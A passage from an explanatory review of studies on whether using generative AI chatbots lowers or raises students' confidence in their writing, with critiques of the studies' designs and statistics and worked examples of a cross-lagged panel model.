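Upward comparison can also encourage people. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, describe two reactions to a superior performance. One is contrast, in which people dwell on their distance from the other performer and feel less capable. The other is assimilation, in which they treat the performance as information about how to improve. Wang and colleagues surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Students who more often compared their abilities with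 AI tended to be more anxious about AI taking their future jobs, but also more motivated to learn about AI. The survey didn't cover confidence in writing, so it shows only that comparison can go with both kinds of reaction.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers compared passages without knowing that AI had produced some of them, then learned this and discussed their earlier preferences. One had never thought a machine "capable of style" and found the discovery scary. The researchers conclude that such encounters erode writers' confidence in their taste and in their ability to recognise AI text. Writers could lose confidence in these judgements and still be confident in their ability to write.

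*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* reports an experiment that found an effect in the opposite direction. People who saw creative work that they believed AI had made were more confident in their own creative abilities than people who believed a human peer had made it. The effect was weaker for fact-based work, where people regard AI as their equal or better. So a good paragraph may discourage Dana less when she knows that a chatbot wrote it. But the experiment compared only the AI and human labels, so it doesn't show whether seeing the work raised or lowered either group's confidence compared with seeing nothing. The difference may also shrink as people's opinion of AI writing improves.

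Bad output can lower confidence too. Zhang, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, taught basic programming to 58 design students who had never programmed, then gave them three hours to make an interactive poster. Half could use Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The students with the chatbot became less confident in their own creativity, but the others did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to frustration with confusing and unpredictable code. Two students in the chatbot group couldn't finish because their code failed. Unlike the turn-by-turn essay study, this one had a comparison group, but programming a poster is very different from writing.

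The study's statistics also need checking. Zhang and colleagues report that experts scored the chatbot group's posters significantly lower overall, at 72.19 against 76.61, with a test statistic of 2.10. Given the reported spread of scores, a difference of that size among 56 posters should give a statistic of about 0.9, which is far from significant. The error may not extend to the confidence ratings, but it is a reason not to rely on them.

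In a single session, participants in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) wrote letters or reflections about gratitude, some with an AI that wrote alongside them and others with an AI that guided their own writing. The two groups did not differ significantly in writing self-efficacy. But one session is too short for missed practice to matter, so testing whether AI use erodes confidence requires evidence from people who write with AI repeatedly.

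### Four essays over four months

The best-known study of that kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is about brain activity. In the four-month study, 54 people, mostly students, from five universities around Boston each wrote three short essays in separate sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used a search engine without AI answers, and the third used no tools. Everyone had 20 minutes per essay and wore a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity.

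The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning the signals from different points on the scalp were less closely linked than in the other groups. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as lower mental engagement and call the long-term harm from delegating "cognitive debt". In interviews after each essay, they also asked people, among other things, to quote a sentence from it and say how much of it was theirs.

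| Session | Measure | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave no correct quotation | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 2 | Gave no correct quotation | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 3 | Gave no correct quotation | 6 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 1 | Claimed full ownership | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | Claimed full ownership | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
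| 3 | Claimed full ownership | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The table supports the claim that people remember less of an essay, and feel less ownership of it, when ChatGPT helps to write it. It contains little evidence that these effects build up with use, which would make ChatGPT users do worse with each essay. Most of the gap in quoting disappeared after the first session, once people knew the question was coming, and the ChatGPT group's sense of ownership rose and then fell slightly.

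The fourth session comes closest to a test of erosion, because nine people from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools. Nine from the group without tools used ChatGPT, and everyone wrote on a topic they had written about before. The former ChatGPT users had lower connectivity than the group without tools had reached by its third essay, but higher connectivity than that group had in its first. The first essay is the fairer comparison, because the former ChatGPT users were also writing their first unaided essay of the study, though the familiar topic may have helped them.

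In interviews, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users also quoted correctly from what they had written, compared with one of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT. Forgetting was therefore associated with using ChatGPT at the time, not with having used it before. All 18 preferred their new essay to their earlier one, so the former ChatGPT users all preferred the one they had written alone. That is a mildly encouraging sign for confidence, although a second attempt at a topic is usually better than the first.

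In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize the sample size of Kosmyna and colleagues' study. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That target is strict, but even the more usual 80% would require about 100 people, nearly double the 54 who took part, and only 18 came to the fourth session. They also found that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they corrected for so many, and that their discussion states the fourth-session quoting result backwards.

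Stanković and colleagues also argue that someone who says half of an essay is hers may be right, so a low ownership rating needn't mean that she feels less capable. They note that people who used a search engine quoted from their essays as well as people who used no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside help in general builds up cognitive debt. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the study's researchers ask readers to treat its conclusions as preliminary.

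The most serious limitation for the question of confidence is that the interviewers never asked people whether they believed they could write an essay alone. They asked about quoting, ownership and satisfaction, but a person who can't quote her essay may still feel sure she could write a new one.

Song and colleagues measured writing self-efficacy twice, and their averages go against the idea that AI use lowers confidence. The four students with full AI support averaged 82.2, and the two without AI averaged 61.8. But with groups this small, one student with unusually low confidence could account for the gap, and the statistical uncertainty is so wide that the true difference could favour either group.

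### Why low confidence could lead to AI use

In the compensation account, low confidence leads to AI use. Du and Yu trace this account to research by Kardefelt-Winther, who argued that much heavy internet use is a way of coping with existing problems. For example, a student who has just had harsh comments on a short story expects the next one to go badly, so starting it is unpleasant. A chatbot lets her avoid this by giving her usable text before she finds out whether she could write any herself. The immediate relief makes her likely to use the chatbot again next time.

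Bandura's theory fits the idea that low confidence leads to AI use as well as it fits the idea that AI use erodes confidence. He expected people to avoid tasks they doubt they can do. A student who avoided writing an essay used to hand in nothing and fail. Now she can hand in one written by a chatbot, so avoiding the work has much milder consequences.

Du and Yu suggest that compensation should also be faster. A student can turn to a chatbot the same evening she gets a bad mark, while missed practice might take months to affect her confidence. If so, a year-long study is more likely to detect compensation than erosion, even if the two are equally strong in the long run.

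Compensating for low confidence can't be the only reason people use AI. Confident writers also use it when a report is dull or a deadline is close. Some doubtful writers ask a friend or a tutor instead, and a student who finds fluent AI text discouraging has a reason to avoid it. The compensation account only requires that the same person relies on AI more after her confidence has dropped.

*The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* offers some support for the idea that low confidence leads to AI use. It surveyed 428 students at five universities in eastern China. The students first rated their academic self-efficacy and stress, and three weeks later rated how useful they found generative AI and how dependent they were on it. Those with lower self-efficacy later reported more dependence (a standardised coefficient of −0.233). They also tended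 to be more stressed and to find AI more useful, and including the links through these two factors brings the total association to −0.386. This is what one would expect if students use AI to escape an unpleasant task.

The three-week gap doesn't establish whether low confidence or dependence on AI came first, though, because the students rated their dependence only once, at the end. Someone who had relied on AI all year, and had lost confidence because of it, would have given a low self-efficacy rating at the start and a high dependence rating three weeks later. The study also compares students with one another, and its questions concern academic work in general. One dependence item is about feeling anxious when AI isn't available, and an anxious student might agree with it for reasons that have little to do with how much AI she uses.

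### A year among literature students

Du and Yu designed their study to distinguish between the two explanations. They surveyed undergraduates in Chinese Language and Literature at three universities in eastern China in February, April, September and November 2025. They removed three people for careless answers, which left 387 students, and 298 of these completed all four waves. Those who dropped out started with about the same confidence and reliance as those who stayed.

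In each wave, students rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Six were about reliance on AI, such as "I rely on AI tools to generate ideas for my literary writing assignments", and seven were about confidence in writing poetry, prose and short fiction. One of the confidence statements was about the student's ability to write an original short story in their own voice. The wording doesn't rule out help from AI, but writing a story in one's own voice comes close to writing alone. Du and Yu did not record which AI tools the students used or what they asked for, and they did not measure trust.

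Average reliance stayed between 2.96 and 2.97 all year, and average confidence between 3.21 and 3.23. Individual students' scores changed much more. The correlation between confidence in February and confidence in November was only .35, so many of the more confident students in February were no longer among the more confident in November. Du and Yu analysed these individual changes.

The method is a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. A panel is a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, and the random intercept is each person's usual level. "Cross-lagged" means that the model uses each variable to help predict the other in the next round of questions. An invented literature student, Lin, serves as an example of the steps.

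The model first separates Lin's usual levels of confidence and reliance from her temporary ups and downs. Suppose her usual confidence is 3.5 and her usual reliance is 2.5. To find these levels, the model uses the whole sample to estimate how much of the difference between students persists from wave to wave. Averaging her four scores would be cruder, because a low score in one wave would also lower the average it is compared with.

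The next step is to express each score as a distance from the usual level. In February, harsh comments on a story lower Lin's confidence to 2.5, which is 1 point below her usual level. Her reliance is at its usual 2.5, so its distance is 0.

The model then uses both distances to predict the next wave. Lin's reliance in April depends partly on how unusual her reliance was in February, which adds nothing here, and partly on how unusual her confidence was. Du and Yu estimated this second link at −0.239 points of reliance for each point of confidence:

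predicted reliance in April = 2.5 + (−0.239 × −1) = 2.74

For the other direction, suppose that Lin's confidence was normal in February but her reliance was 3.5, a point above her usual. The estimated link from reliance to later confidence is −0.098:

predicted confidence in April = 3.5 + (−0.098 × 1) = 3.40

The model makes these predictions for all the students and all three gaps between waves, and chooses the coefficients that fit the data best.

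Researchers usually report such links in standardised form, which measures changes in standard deviations, a unit of how much the scores typically vary.

| Path | Account | Standardised coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence, then more reliance | Compensation | −.276 | below .001 |
| More reliance, then lower confidence | Erosion | −.085 | .072 |

Both coefficients are negative because high reliance goes with low confidence in both accounts. When students' confidence fell below its usual level, their reliance tended to be above its usual level at the next wave. Confidence also tended to be low after reliance had been high, but this effect was weaker and not statistically significant at the usual .05 level.

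Du and Yu argue that this second result isn't evidence against erosion. They calculate that a study like theirs had only a 53.2% chance of detecting an erosion effect as small as the one they estimated. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 700 students.

The 53.2% figure is less informative than it sounds, because Du and Yu calculated it by assuming that the true effect equals their estimate. On that assumption, any result that narrowly misses significance will come out at around 50%. The range of effects that fit the data, roughly −.18 to +.01, is more useful. Reliance might have no effect on later confidence, or an effect about two thirds as large as the estimate for compensation. Among the 298 students who completed every wave, the erosion coefficient was −.100 with a p-value of .037, which would have counted as significant. Together, these results are best read as weak signs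 of erosion.

The study does provide good evidence that compensation was the larger of the two paths over these intervals. A direct test rejected the hypothesis that they were equally strong (p = .003). Du and Yu are wary of this comparison because they had a much better chance of detecting compensation than the other path. They may be too wary. The two estimates have almost the same standard error (.050 and .048), so the study measured both paths about equally precisely, and compensation was easier to detect because it was larger.

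The stable averages count against a simple version of erosion, in which a year with AI leaves students noticeably less confident, but they don't rule out erosion either. Average reliance didn't rise, so average confidence wouldn't be expected to fall even if rising reliance and falling confidence are linked. The students' literature courses might also have raised their confidence while AI use held it back. And any damage from their first months with ChatGPT would have happened before February 2025.

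Comparing students with themselves over time doesn't prove that they use AI to compensate for low confidence. A separate event could affect both their confidence and their reliance on AI, even when one changes before the other. If Lin falls ill in the spring, she may feel less capable in April and then rely on AI in September to catch up on the work she missed.

The summer gap adds to this doubt. The April and September waves were about 21 weeks apart and the other waves about nine, yet the compensation path was nearly the same over the summer (−.250 scale points) as during term (−.231). Du and Yu conclude that the effect survives a break in teaching. However, one might expect a passing loss of confidence in April to matter less by September, and a slowly changing cause behind both variables, such as waning interest in the degree, would also produce similar figures across long and short gaps.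 The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some weakening over the summer.

Du and Yu also tested whether students who generally relied more on AI were generally less confident. The estimated correlation between students' usual reliance and usual confidence was −.342, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = .133). They calculate that settling the question would take about 1,000 students.

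### How the two could form a loop

Erosion and compensation can occur together. A discouraged student might turn to AI, miss the practice that would have restored her confidence, and so turn to AI again. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar idea from Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and technology students. In their "cognitive debt cycle", delegating tasks weakens students' ability to do them independently, which makes them rely on AI more. Their cycle is about ability, but a loss of confidence could produce the same cycle even if the student's ability hadn't changed.

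The estimates from the literature students give an idea of how strong such a loop might be. The calculation uses the two links between confidence and reliance, along with how much of an unusual score carries over to the next wave, which Du and Yu put at about .42 for confidence and .32 for reliance. These carry-over figures are standardised, so applying them to points on the scale is an approximation. The table shows the results for Lin after her bad February, first with both links and then with the erosion link set to zero.

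| Wave | Reliance, both links | Confidence, both links | Confidence, no erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| April | 2.74 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| September | 2.68 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| November | 2.61 | 3.40 | 3.43 |

Lin's reliance rises by about a quarter of a point and then drifts back, and her confidence recovers most of the way by November, so she doesn't spiral downwards. Erosion slows the recovery by only two or three hundredths of a point. Doubling the erosion link, which brings it near the strong end of its plausible range, slows the recovery further but still doesn't produce a spiral.

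That is reassuring about a single setback, but a student who gets harsh comments every term loses confidence again before she has fully recovered from the last drop. More importantly, the model treats her usual confidence as fixed for the year. If years of delegating to AI gradually lowered that usual level from 3.5 to 3, a study of this length would be unlikely to detect it.

Du and Yu recommend that teachers address students' self-doubt before trying to restrict AI. They suggest asking for complete, unaided, ungraded drafts early in the term and giving feedback on what each student did well. This should help under either explanation, because it gives doubtful students a success of their own and restores practice they may have lost by delegating writing to AI. Du and Yu did not try this with the students they surveyed, so it remains unknown whether an early success would reduce reliance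 on AI later in the year.

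## The case that repeated AI help builds writers' confidence

In contrast to the erosion explanation, Huang and Chen (2026) argue in *Beyond grammar* that writers become more confident when they regularly get help from a chatbot. They studied university students who used ChatGPT while learning to write in Chinese as a second language, and they connect the chatbot's help to all four of Bandura's sources of self-efficacy.

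ChatGPT can point out a mistake while a student is still writing, so she can fix it straight away, whereas a teacher's comments usually come after she has handed the essay in. She can therefore have many small successes in one sitting, which Huang and Chen count as mastery experiences. When ChatGPT corrects her sentence, she can compare it with her own and see what a good one looks like, which is a form of learning by example. A neutral reply may also work as mild encouragement and is less stressful than criticism from a person. One student felt more relaxed because ChatGPT corrected mistakes quickly, and "dared to write longer sentences".

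The link to mastery is the most important part of the argument, because mastery is the most powerful source of self-efficacy, but it is also the easiest to question. According to *The mediating and moderating roles of achievement goal orientation*, a study of AI feedback on English writing, feedback works mainly through persuasion, and through mastery only when it leads to a successful revision. Who does the revising also matters, because Bandura expected people to gain less confidence from a success they credit to an aid.

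Good results also depend on how well the writer prompts. *Unravelling the relationship between self-efficacy and self-regulated strategies in GenAI-assisted writing* points out that people who prompt badly may get generic feedback that doesn't suit their purpose, which could lower their confidence.

### Two courses that included AI help

Huang and Chen compared two third-year classes at a university in eastern China over eight weeks. The 28 students in one class could use ChatGPT-4.0 while writing their weekly compositions, and the 25 in the other wrote the same compositions without AI. The same teacher taught both classes and marked their work. The ChatGPT class had two training sessions on using the chatbot to revise their writing rather than produce it, and the researchers periodically checked the chat logs for copying.

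Before and after the course, students rated 15 statements about their writing on a scale of 1 to 5. The statements covered ideation (having and organising ideas), conventions (such as grammar and punctuation) and self-regulation (such as staying focused and coping with frustration).

| Part of writing confidence | ChatGPT class | Class without AI | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 3.76 to 4.16 (+0.40) | 3.64 to 3.73 (+0.09) | 0.31 |
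| Conventions | 3.69 to 4.16 (+0.47) | 3.75 to 3.81 (+0.06) | 0.41 |
| Self-regulation | 3.71 to 4.04 (+0.33) | 3.62 to 3.73 (+0.11) | 0.22 |

Huang and Chen compared the classes' final scores, which differed significantly on all three parts (p-values from .016 to .041). After a simple correction for running three tests, only ideation would remain significant, and only barely. Comparing final scores also slightly exaggerates the benefit for ideation and self-regulation, because the ChatGPT class started a little ahead on both.

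The students' writing improved as well. Both classes wrote a timed essay without AI at the beginning and end of the course. The ChatGPT class's average rose from 10.57 to 12.14 out of 15, and the other class's from 10.40 to 11.02. If using ChatGPT had deprived students of valuable practice, one would expect them to improve less than the other class. Their training may have prevented this, since they were supposed to write their own compositions and ask for help with particular problems.

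The study's main weakness is that it had only one class of each kind. Any other difference between the classes, such as a few enthusiastic students who encouraged the rest, would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The extra training might also have raised confidence. The other class had no individual help while writing, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT is better for confidence than help from a person.

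Huang and Chen describe an experiment by Huang and Mizumoto with 327 Japanese students of English, in which the ChatGPT group finished with higher writing self-efficacy than the control group. But *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?* (Fu, 2026), a review of 26 studies, lists one from Vietnam in which 50 students did English projects led by either ChatGPT or a teacher, and self-efficacy rose equally in both groups. If that result is typical, students gain confidence from timely help, and a chatbot's advantage is that it is always available.

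A longer course produced a more mixed picture. *Self-Efficacy and Strategy in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, a conference paper, followed 32 Chinese doctoral students through a 16-week course on writing in English with AI. The researchers tracked three kinds of confidence using surveys, logs and interviews:

- Writing self-efficacy rose gradually, especially for grammar and organisation.
- AI self-efficacy rose early and then levelled off.
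- Confidence in revising stayed low for higher-order changes, which usually means changes to the argument or structure and not to individual sentences.

The different timing suggests that students weren't just reporting one general feeling about the course. Learning to get useful replies from a chatbot may take only a few weeks, while learning to write academic English takes much longer. A month-long study could therefore find a large rise in AI self-efficacy but miss most of the change in writing self-efficacy.

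In both courses, confidence grew noticeably in grammar, where chatbots are especially helpful. Students may have learned grammar from the corrections, but grammar is also where relying on the chatbot is easiest, so they may feel more confident because they know it will catch their mistakes. Either explanation fits the doctoral students' low confidence in larger revisions, because deciding whether an argument works requires judgement that a list of corrections doesn't teach. The paper's abstract doesn't report the size of the changes or mention a group without AI, so it can't establish that AI caused them.

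### Design students from one day to the next

The courses measured confidence weeks apart. Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, asked 260 Chinese design students to fill in a short diary on 14 teaching days. Each evening, they rated how much they had used generative AI in their design work that day and how confident they were about tasks such as generating ideas and improving work after feedback. The students completed almost 98% of the diaries.

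Like Du and Yu, Li and colleagues separated each student's usual level from the variation around it. Students tended to be slightly more confident on the next teaching day when they had used AI more than usual (standardised coefficient 0.043, 95% interval 0.006 to 0.077). They also tended to use AI slightly more on the next teaching day when they had been more confident than usual (0.059, interval 0.023 to 0.095).

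These effects are tiny. Converting the first one into points on the seven-point scale, using the reported spread of scores, gives the following rough result:

0.8 points more AI use than usual → 0.036 points more confidence the next day

The gains also would not add up over a term, because when a student's confidence is unusually high one day, only about 14% of the excess carries over to the next. If she kept her AI use 0.8 points above its usual level every day, the model implies that her extra confidence would level off at about 0.042 points, barely more than after the first day.

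Students who generally used AI more were also generally more confident, with a correlation of 0.32, but the correlation between a student's own AI use and confidence on the same day was only 0.04.

Li and colleagues also asked students at the start of the study about everyday hassles, such as time pressure and problems with friends. Students with more hassles tended to use AI more and feel less confident, but their confidence was more closely linked to how much they had used AI the day before. This fits the idea that AI helps by relieving pressure. But the study measured hassles only once, so it can't show whether AI helped more on stressful days.

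Both links were positive in the diaries, whereas both were negative in Du and Yu's year-long study of literature students. There are several possible reasons:

- **What counted as AI use.** Du and Yu asked about relying on AI for writing. Li and colleagues asked how far AI had been part of the day's work, so a student who critically compared five AI sketches could score as high as one who handed in the first sketch unchanged.
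- **The time between measurements.** A student who makes progress on a poster with AI on Tuesday has less left to do on Wednesday, and is right to feel more confident of finishing it. After two months, that poster no longer matters, but missed practice might.
- **The subject.** Design students can use generated images as raw material for their own designs. For literature students, composing the text is much of what they are there to learn.
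- **The confidence questions.** Du and Yu asked about writing a story in one's own voice. One of the diary statements was "Today, I believe I can complete my design learning tasks", and a student could agree with it because she expected to have AI.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so it isn't possible to tell which differences matter. They conflict less than they seem to about whether AI use affects confidence, because Du and Yu's estimate of erosion was weak and compatible with no effect. They conflict more clearly about what happens after confidence changes. Literature students relied on AI more after their confidence fell, while design students used it more after their confidence rose. Both could be true if discouraged students use AI to avoid a task and confident students use it to experiment.

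### Confidence also rises in ordinary writing courses

Students often become more confident during a writing course whether or not it includes AI. In *Student Perspectives on Writing Self-Efficacy in First-Year Composition*, Ferris and Eckstein (2026) studied 252 students in ten-week writing courses at a Californian university in autumn 2023. The study wasn't about AI, and the teachers taught as usual.

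Among the 188 students who completed surveys in both the first and last weeks, overall writing self-efficacy rose significantly. They felt better about themselves as writers, their finished work and writing at university, but their answers about their writing process hardly changed. In end-of-term journals, 175 of the 199 comments about confidence described an increase and only nine described a decrease. Students credited feedback, practice, the design of the course and their own effort. The teachers had not introduced a chatbot that term, but if they had, the increase could easily have been wrongly attributed to it.

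Part of the increase may have had little to do with the teaching. Ferris and Eckstein cite a review that found writing self-efficacy tends to drop when students start a new course or a new kind of writing. A survey in the first week could measure their confidence at a low point, and some would then recover as the course became familiar. The finding is also a reason to doubt that confidence gained in one course, with or without AI, will last into the next.

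So 16 weeks of writing and teaching could explain the doctoral students' whole rise in confidence. The study of students learning Chinese is stronger because it had a comparison class, whose confidence rose by only about a tenth of a point. The teacher had already taught both classes writing for about a year, so there was probably less of a first-week dip in confidence to recover from.

*SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (Schotter, Kawas and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Maine course in which students spent half a semester writing, coding and making media without AI, then did similar tasks with it. The first half was meant to make students confident in their own skills and teach them enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Among the 31 students who promptly completed both surveys, confidence in creative media rose during the half with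 AI. This is encouraging, but a comparison group is also needed here, because eight more weeks of practice without AI might have had the same effect.

### Confidence with the chatbot and without it

Even with a good comparison group, a rise in confidence may partly be a rise in AI self-efficacy. Huang and Chen's questionnaire can't fully separate that from confidence in writing without AI, because statements such as "I can write grammatically correct sentences" didn't specify whether the student had AI. The students also wrote an essay without ChatGPT in the same final test, which should have made their unaided ability easier to judge. If they answered the questionnaire after that essay, they probably had their own writing in mind, but Huang and Chen don't give the order.

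The interviews suggest that some of the students' confidence depended on the chatbot. One student said, "With it there, I'm not afraid to make mistakes", so it is unclear how she would feel without it. Five of the 12 students interviewed worried about depending on ChatGPT or about their writing becoming formulaic. One felt she had to consult it before starting to write, and another had stopped editing her own work. Such students could rate their confidence highly at the end of a course and still feel anxious in an exam.

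Schotter and colleagues found a simple way to separate the two beliefs. In week 7, they had students answer a questionnaire about academic writing twice, once with its usual instructions and once rating their ability "while having access to generative AI tools". The difference between a student's two scores is an estimate of how much of her confidence depends on having AI. The usual instructions don't rule out AI, so adding "without AI" to them would make the comparison clearer.

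Reviews can obscure the difference between confidence in using AI and confidence in writing, even when the original studies measure them separately. Fu combined AI self-efficacy, technology self-efficacy and writing self-efficacy into one category, then reported that self-efficacy played a consistent role across eight studies. That may be reasonable for a broad overview of the research, but a teacher can't tell from it whether students became more confident in their own writing.

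### Experiments that tested people without AI

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers give AI help to a random selection of writers for several weeks, take it away, and then ask all the writers, including those who never had it, how confident they are about writing alone. Each existing randomised study includes part of this design.

*As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* (Liu and Shi, 2026) measured writing confidence after only one round of feedback. Liu and Shi randomly assigned 312 undergraduates to receive essay comments from Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5 model, comments from a teacher, or no real feedback, and included 287 of them in the final analysis. Feedback from either source raised the quality of the revised essays by about six points out of 100 compared with the group without feedback. But it raised writing self-efficacy by only about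 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and this rise didn't explain the better essays.

The timing of the questionnaire makes this a poor test of the mastery argument. Students rated their confidence after reading the comments but before revising, so they hadn't yet had a chance to succeed. Reading feedback did little for their confidence by itself, as Bandura would expect of persuasion. A second rating after the revision might not have shown much more, because the revised essays in all three groups scored lower on average than the first drafts. Liu and Shi think the scores fell because students had less time and revised at the end of a long session.

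In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the lab sessions allowed AI and provided a GPT-4o account, and the other half banned AI. About a week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI or other resources. In this second essay, students who had been allowed AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. They had also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test straight after the learning session.

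These students learned more but didn't feel that they had. On a scale from 0 to 10, both groups rated their own knowledge about three points higher after the session than before, and the difference between the groups was only 0.02 points. They gave these ratings before taking the test, so they hadn't seen a score. Students might also have credited some of their progress to the AI. Either way, improving doesn't automatically make students more confident. However, the ratings covered knowledge of the topic, and the follow-up a week later didn't measure students' confidence in their writing.

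Another experiment found that people did worse after losing access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half of them with AI. Everyone then did three final problems without it. People who had used AI skipped more of these problems and solved 76% of them, compared with 89% in the other group. The researchers found the same pattern in earlier experiments, including with mathematics.

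Bandura expected people with low self-efficacy to give up sooner, so skipping problems might reflect lower confidence. But people may also skip them because working alone feels slow after working with AI. The study measured performance and persistence, not confidence in writing, and losing a tool mid-session is more abrupt than writing without it a week later.

A study of mathematics students shows that confidence in finished work is a poor guide to confidence in the next task. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with early access to AI help got higher marks on their proof homework, but there was no clear evidence that they did better on new proofs by themselves. One student felt more confident that a completed solution was correct, but answered "not entirely" when asked about confidence with new problems.

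## Whether the kind of help requested changes confidence

Comparing people who write with and without AI leaves out what the AI users ask it to do. A writer could use a chatbot for an hour without letting it write a word of her essay, or she could have it rewrite every paragraph. Among the 302 essay writers in Park and colleagues' study, falling confidence was associated with a larger share of editing requests, and recovering confidence with a larger share of reviewing requests. If the requests caused these differences, writers could protect their confidence by asking for criticism instead of corrections. But the participants chose their own requests, so other explanations are possible.

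### Three explanations for the editing result

Suppose Dana asks the chatbot to tighten a paragraph and then rates her confidence a point lower than before. The edit may have discouraged her, because the new version was better than anything she thought she could write. She may have been losing confidence already, and asked for an edit because she doubted she could fix the paragraph herself. Or the paragraph may have been bad, which led her both to ask for an edit and to doubt herself.

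| Explanation | What comes first | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Edits lower confidence | The request | Among equally confident writers, ratings drop more after an edit than after other kinds of help |
| Low confidence leads to editing requests | The drop in confidence | Writers whose latest rating fell are more likely to ask for an edit next |
| A weak draft causes both | The weak draft | Among writers with equally good drafts, editing and falling confidence no longer go together |

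Park and colleagues already have the data to test these predictions. Each mid-session rating falls between two requests, so they could check whether ratings drop after requests for edits and whether such requests tend to follow a drop. The software also saved the essay at every turn, so graders who didn't know the ratings could score each draft.

Scoring the drafts matters because the order of events can be misleading. Suppose Dana notices that her argument doesn't hold together, asks for an edit and then gives a lower confidence rating. The flaw in her argument caused both the request and the drop in confidence, but the edit appears to have caused the drop because the request comes first in the data.

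More than one explanation could be true, since an edit might discourage a writer and her discouragement might lead her to ask for another. That would be a faster version of the loop between erosion and compensation. Writers who lost confidence did ask for back-to-back edits more often, but a bad draft that needed several corrections would produce the same sequence.

### Why naming a problem might protect confidence

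Park and colleagues favour the idea that editing requests can weaken confidence, because the writer leaves decisions about revision to the chatbot. They draw on a 2023 study of teachers' comments, which the psychologist Camilla Mutoni Griffiths, one of its researchers, describes in Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish*. Griffiths and her colleagues call feedback "agentic" if it leaves the student to make the revision. For example, a teacher gives agentic feedback by telling a student that her piece has several mistakes and asking her to reread it, but not by correcting every spelling mistake for her.

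The researchers collected comments from 139 American teachers and showed samples to 1,260 middle and high school students. The students expected agentic comments to require more work but felt they offered more choice. Students, especially Black students, also took such comments as a sign that the teacher believed they could improve.

This suggests feedback that names a problem could help a writer's confidence in two ways. The first is through practice, because if Dana works out how to fix her conclusion, she can take credit for succeeding, which Bandura thought mattered most. The second is through encouragement from the teacher's apparent faith in her, which is unlikely to work as well with a chatbot. A student can infer something about her ability from whether a teacher chooses to correct or explain, but Dana can't do this with a chatbot that reviews her conclusion because she asked it to.

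The students in the 2023 study judged sample comments. Their judgments are good evidence of how students perceive different comments, but not of whether students who receive such comments become more confident.

Criticism could also lower confidence. If a review lists five problems and Dana can't fix any of them, she has had five small failures. Griffiths recommends following criticism with a next step, such as telling a student to begin an unclear section with a plain-language summary. The benefit of a review probably depends on whether the writer can act on it, so it might help a competent writer more than a struggling one.

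### Whether confident writers ask for different help

Alternatively, confident writers may ask for reviews more often. Criticism is less threatening to someone who expects to handle it, while less confident writers may prefer a finished correction. The higher confidence ratings on reviewing turns in the essay study fit this explanation as well as they fit the theory that reviews protect confidence.

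*Unravelling the relationship between self-efficacy and self-regulated strategies in GenAI-assisted writing* offers loose support for the idea that the kind of help requested changes confidence. In a survey of 521 Chinese postgraduates, those with higher AI self-efficacy engaged more with AI feedback, for example by using it to recognise the strengths and weaknesses of their writing. But the researchers surveyed the students only once and didn't measure their confidence in writing without AI. They also assumed from theory that self-efficacy comes before engagement, so their analysis didn't test which comes first.

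In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025) measured the writing self-efficacy of 77 American college students, then asked them to write an essay about automation as if for a grade. The students could choose whether to use a chatbot running GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, and six never used it. The researchers sorted the students' queries into four kinds and estimated how the number of each kind varied with self-efficacy, adjusting for age, gender, race and opinions of ChatGPT.

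| Kind of query | What the student asked for | Difference in queries per extra point of self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ideas, facts or a structure | 18% fewer (not significant) |
| Translating | Text based on an idea the student supplied | 61% fewer |
| Reviewing | An evaluation or revision of existing text | 44% fewer |
| All | A whole essay or a large part of one | 2% fewer (not significant) |

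The percentages come from the model's coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for reviewing is −0.588, and e^−0.588 is about 0.56, so a student who scored one point higher would send about 56% as many reviewing queries.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that confident writers ask for more reviews, because Jelson and colleagues used "reviewing" much more broadly than Park and colleagues did. Only 19 queries asked for feedback and another four asked whether the essay answered the question, while 27 asked for proofreading and 27 asked the chatbot to shorten, rewrite or improve the text. Park and colleagues would probably have counted most of the proofreading and rewriting requests as editing. The result is therefore better evidence that doubtful writers ask for edits than that they ask for criticism.

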